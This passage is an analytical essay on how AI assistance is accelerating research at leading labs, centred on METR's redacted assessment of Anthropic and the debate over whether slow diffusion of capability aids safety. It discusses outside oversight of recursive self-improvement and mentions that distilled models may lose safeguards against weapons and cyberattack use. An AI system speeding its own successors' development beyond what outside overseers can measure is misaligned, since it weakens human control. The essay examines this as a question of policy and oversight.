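AI agents probably make large reinforcement-learning systems easier for everyone to build, but help the leading labs most. The labs can use their strongest models before anyone else, while outsiders get comparable open-weight models some months later. Between August and October 2026, the evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in compute did not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI assistance.

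If that is right, a follower that stays four months behind is falling further behind in capability, because labs at the frontier now make twice as much progress in four months. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. If followers speed up as well, their delay in months could shrink.

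### Deliberate withholding

Labs have always left details out of their papers, sometimes because they seemed unimportant. Anthropic's omissions from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) were more explicit. The report states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and might help rival developers move faster.

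METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where the gaps are but cannot judge whether METR drew the right conclusion. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions in November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full report or the missing information. White (2026) accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. White also described the information as highly commercially sensitive, so the refusal has a commercial motive too. Anthropic evidently thinks that information could help its rivals even without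 code or weights, as OpenAI's charts for o1 may have done.

### Is slow diffusion good for safety?

People who favour slow diffusion argue that each additional group able to build a very capable model adds to the risk that one of them will be careless or malicious, and that a handful of developers is easier to regulate than hundreds. If open-weight models trail the best closed models by six or seven months in cyber capabilities, software companies can also use the closed models during that time to find and fix flaws in their software before every attacker has an equally good tool. Anthropic adds that models distilled from its own are unlikely to keep the safeguards against using them to develop biological weapons or attack computer systems.

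The best reply is that difficult training does little to prevent misuse. The $1,000 Firefox attacks required a downloadable model, but not the ability to reproduce Z.ai's training. The difficulty mainly limits who can build models more capable than the existing ones. That limit still matters a lot if new, more capable systems pose the greatest danger, but in that case the danger comes mainly from the leading labs, whose progress it does not slow.

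Critics of slow diffusion worry that a few companies would control the most capable systems and decide who may use them. These companies' safety claims would also be as hard to test as Google's claims for AlphaChip. If nobody outside a lab can train a comparable model, outsiders can't independently check whether a safety technique works at that scale, or whether a dangerous behaviour comes from the method or from that lab's data.

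Supporters of secrecy can argue that publishing a recipe would not spread power very far. The R1 case suggests that the main beneficiaries would be other companies with spare processors, while a university with four GPUs would gain little. Outside checks also don't require publication, because an inspector can examine a model or a training log without passing the method on to competitors. Over 11 weeks, METR's staff reviewed internal data, interviewed about 15 employees and reached conclusions that Anthropic let them share.

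Confidential inspection is a good answer to the problem of checking, but it currently depends too much on the company being inspected. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, and Anthropic controlled what the public could read. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence, and a duty to keep it confidential, would be in a stronger position. Inspection would do less to reduce concentrated power, because the inspected companies would still be the only ones able to build such systems.

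In the letter, White gives a practical reason to settle the question of access soon. White notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. To enforce such a limit, someone outside the companies would have to measure how fast AI is accelerating their research. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic, but the company will not show Parliament the most informative evidence.
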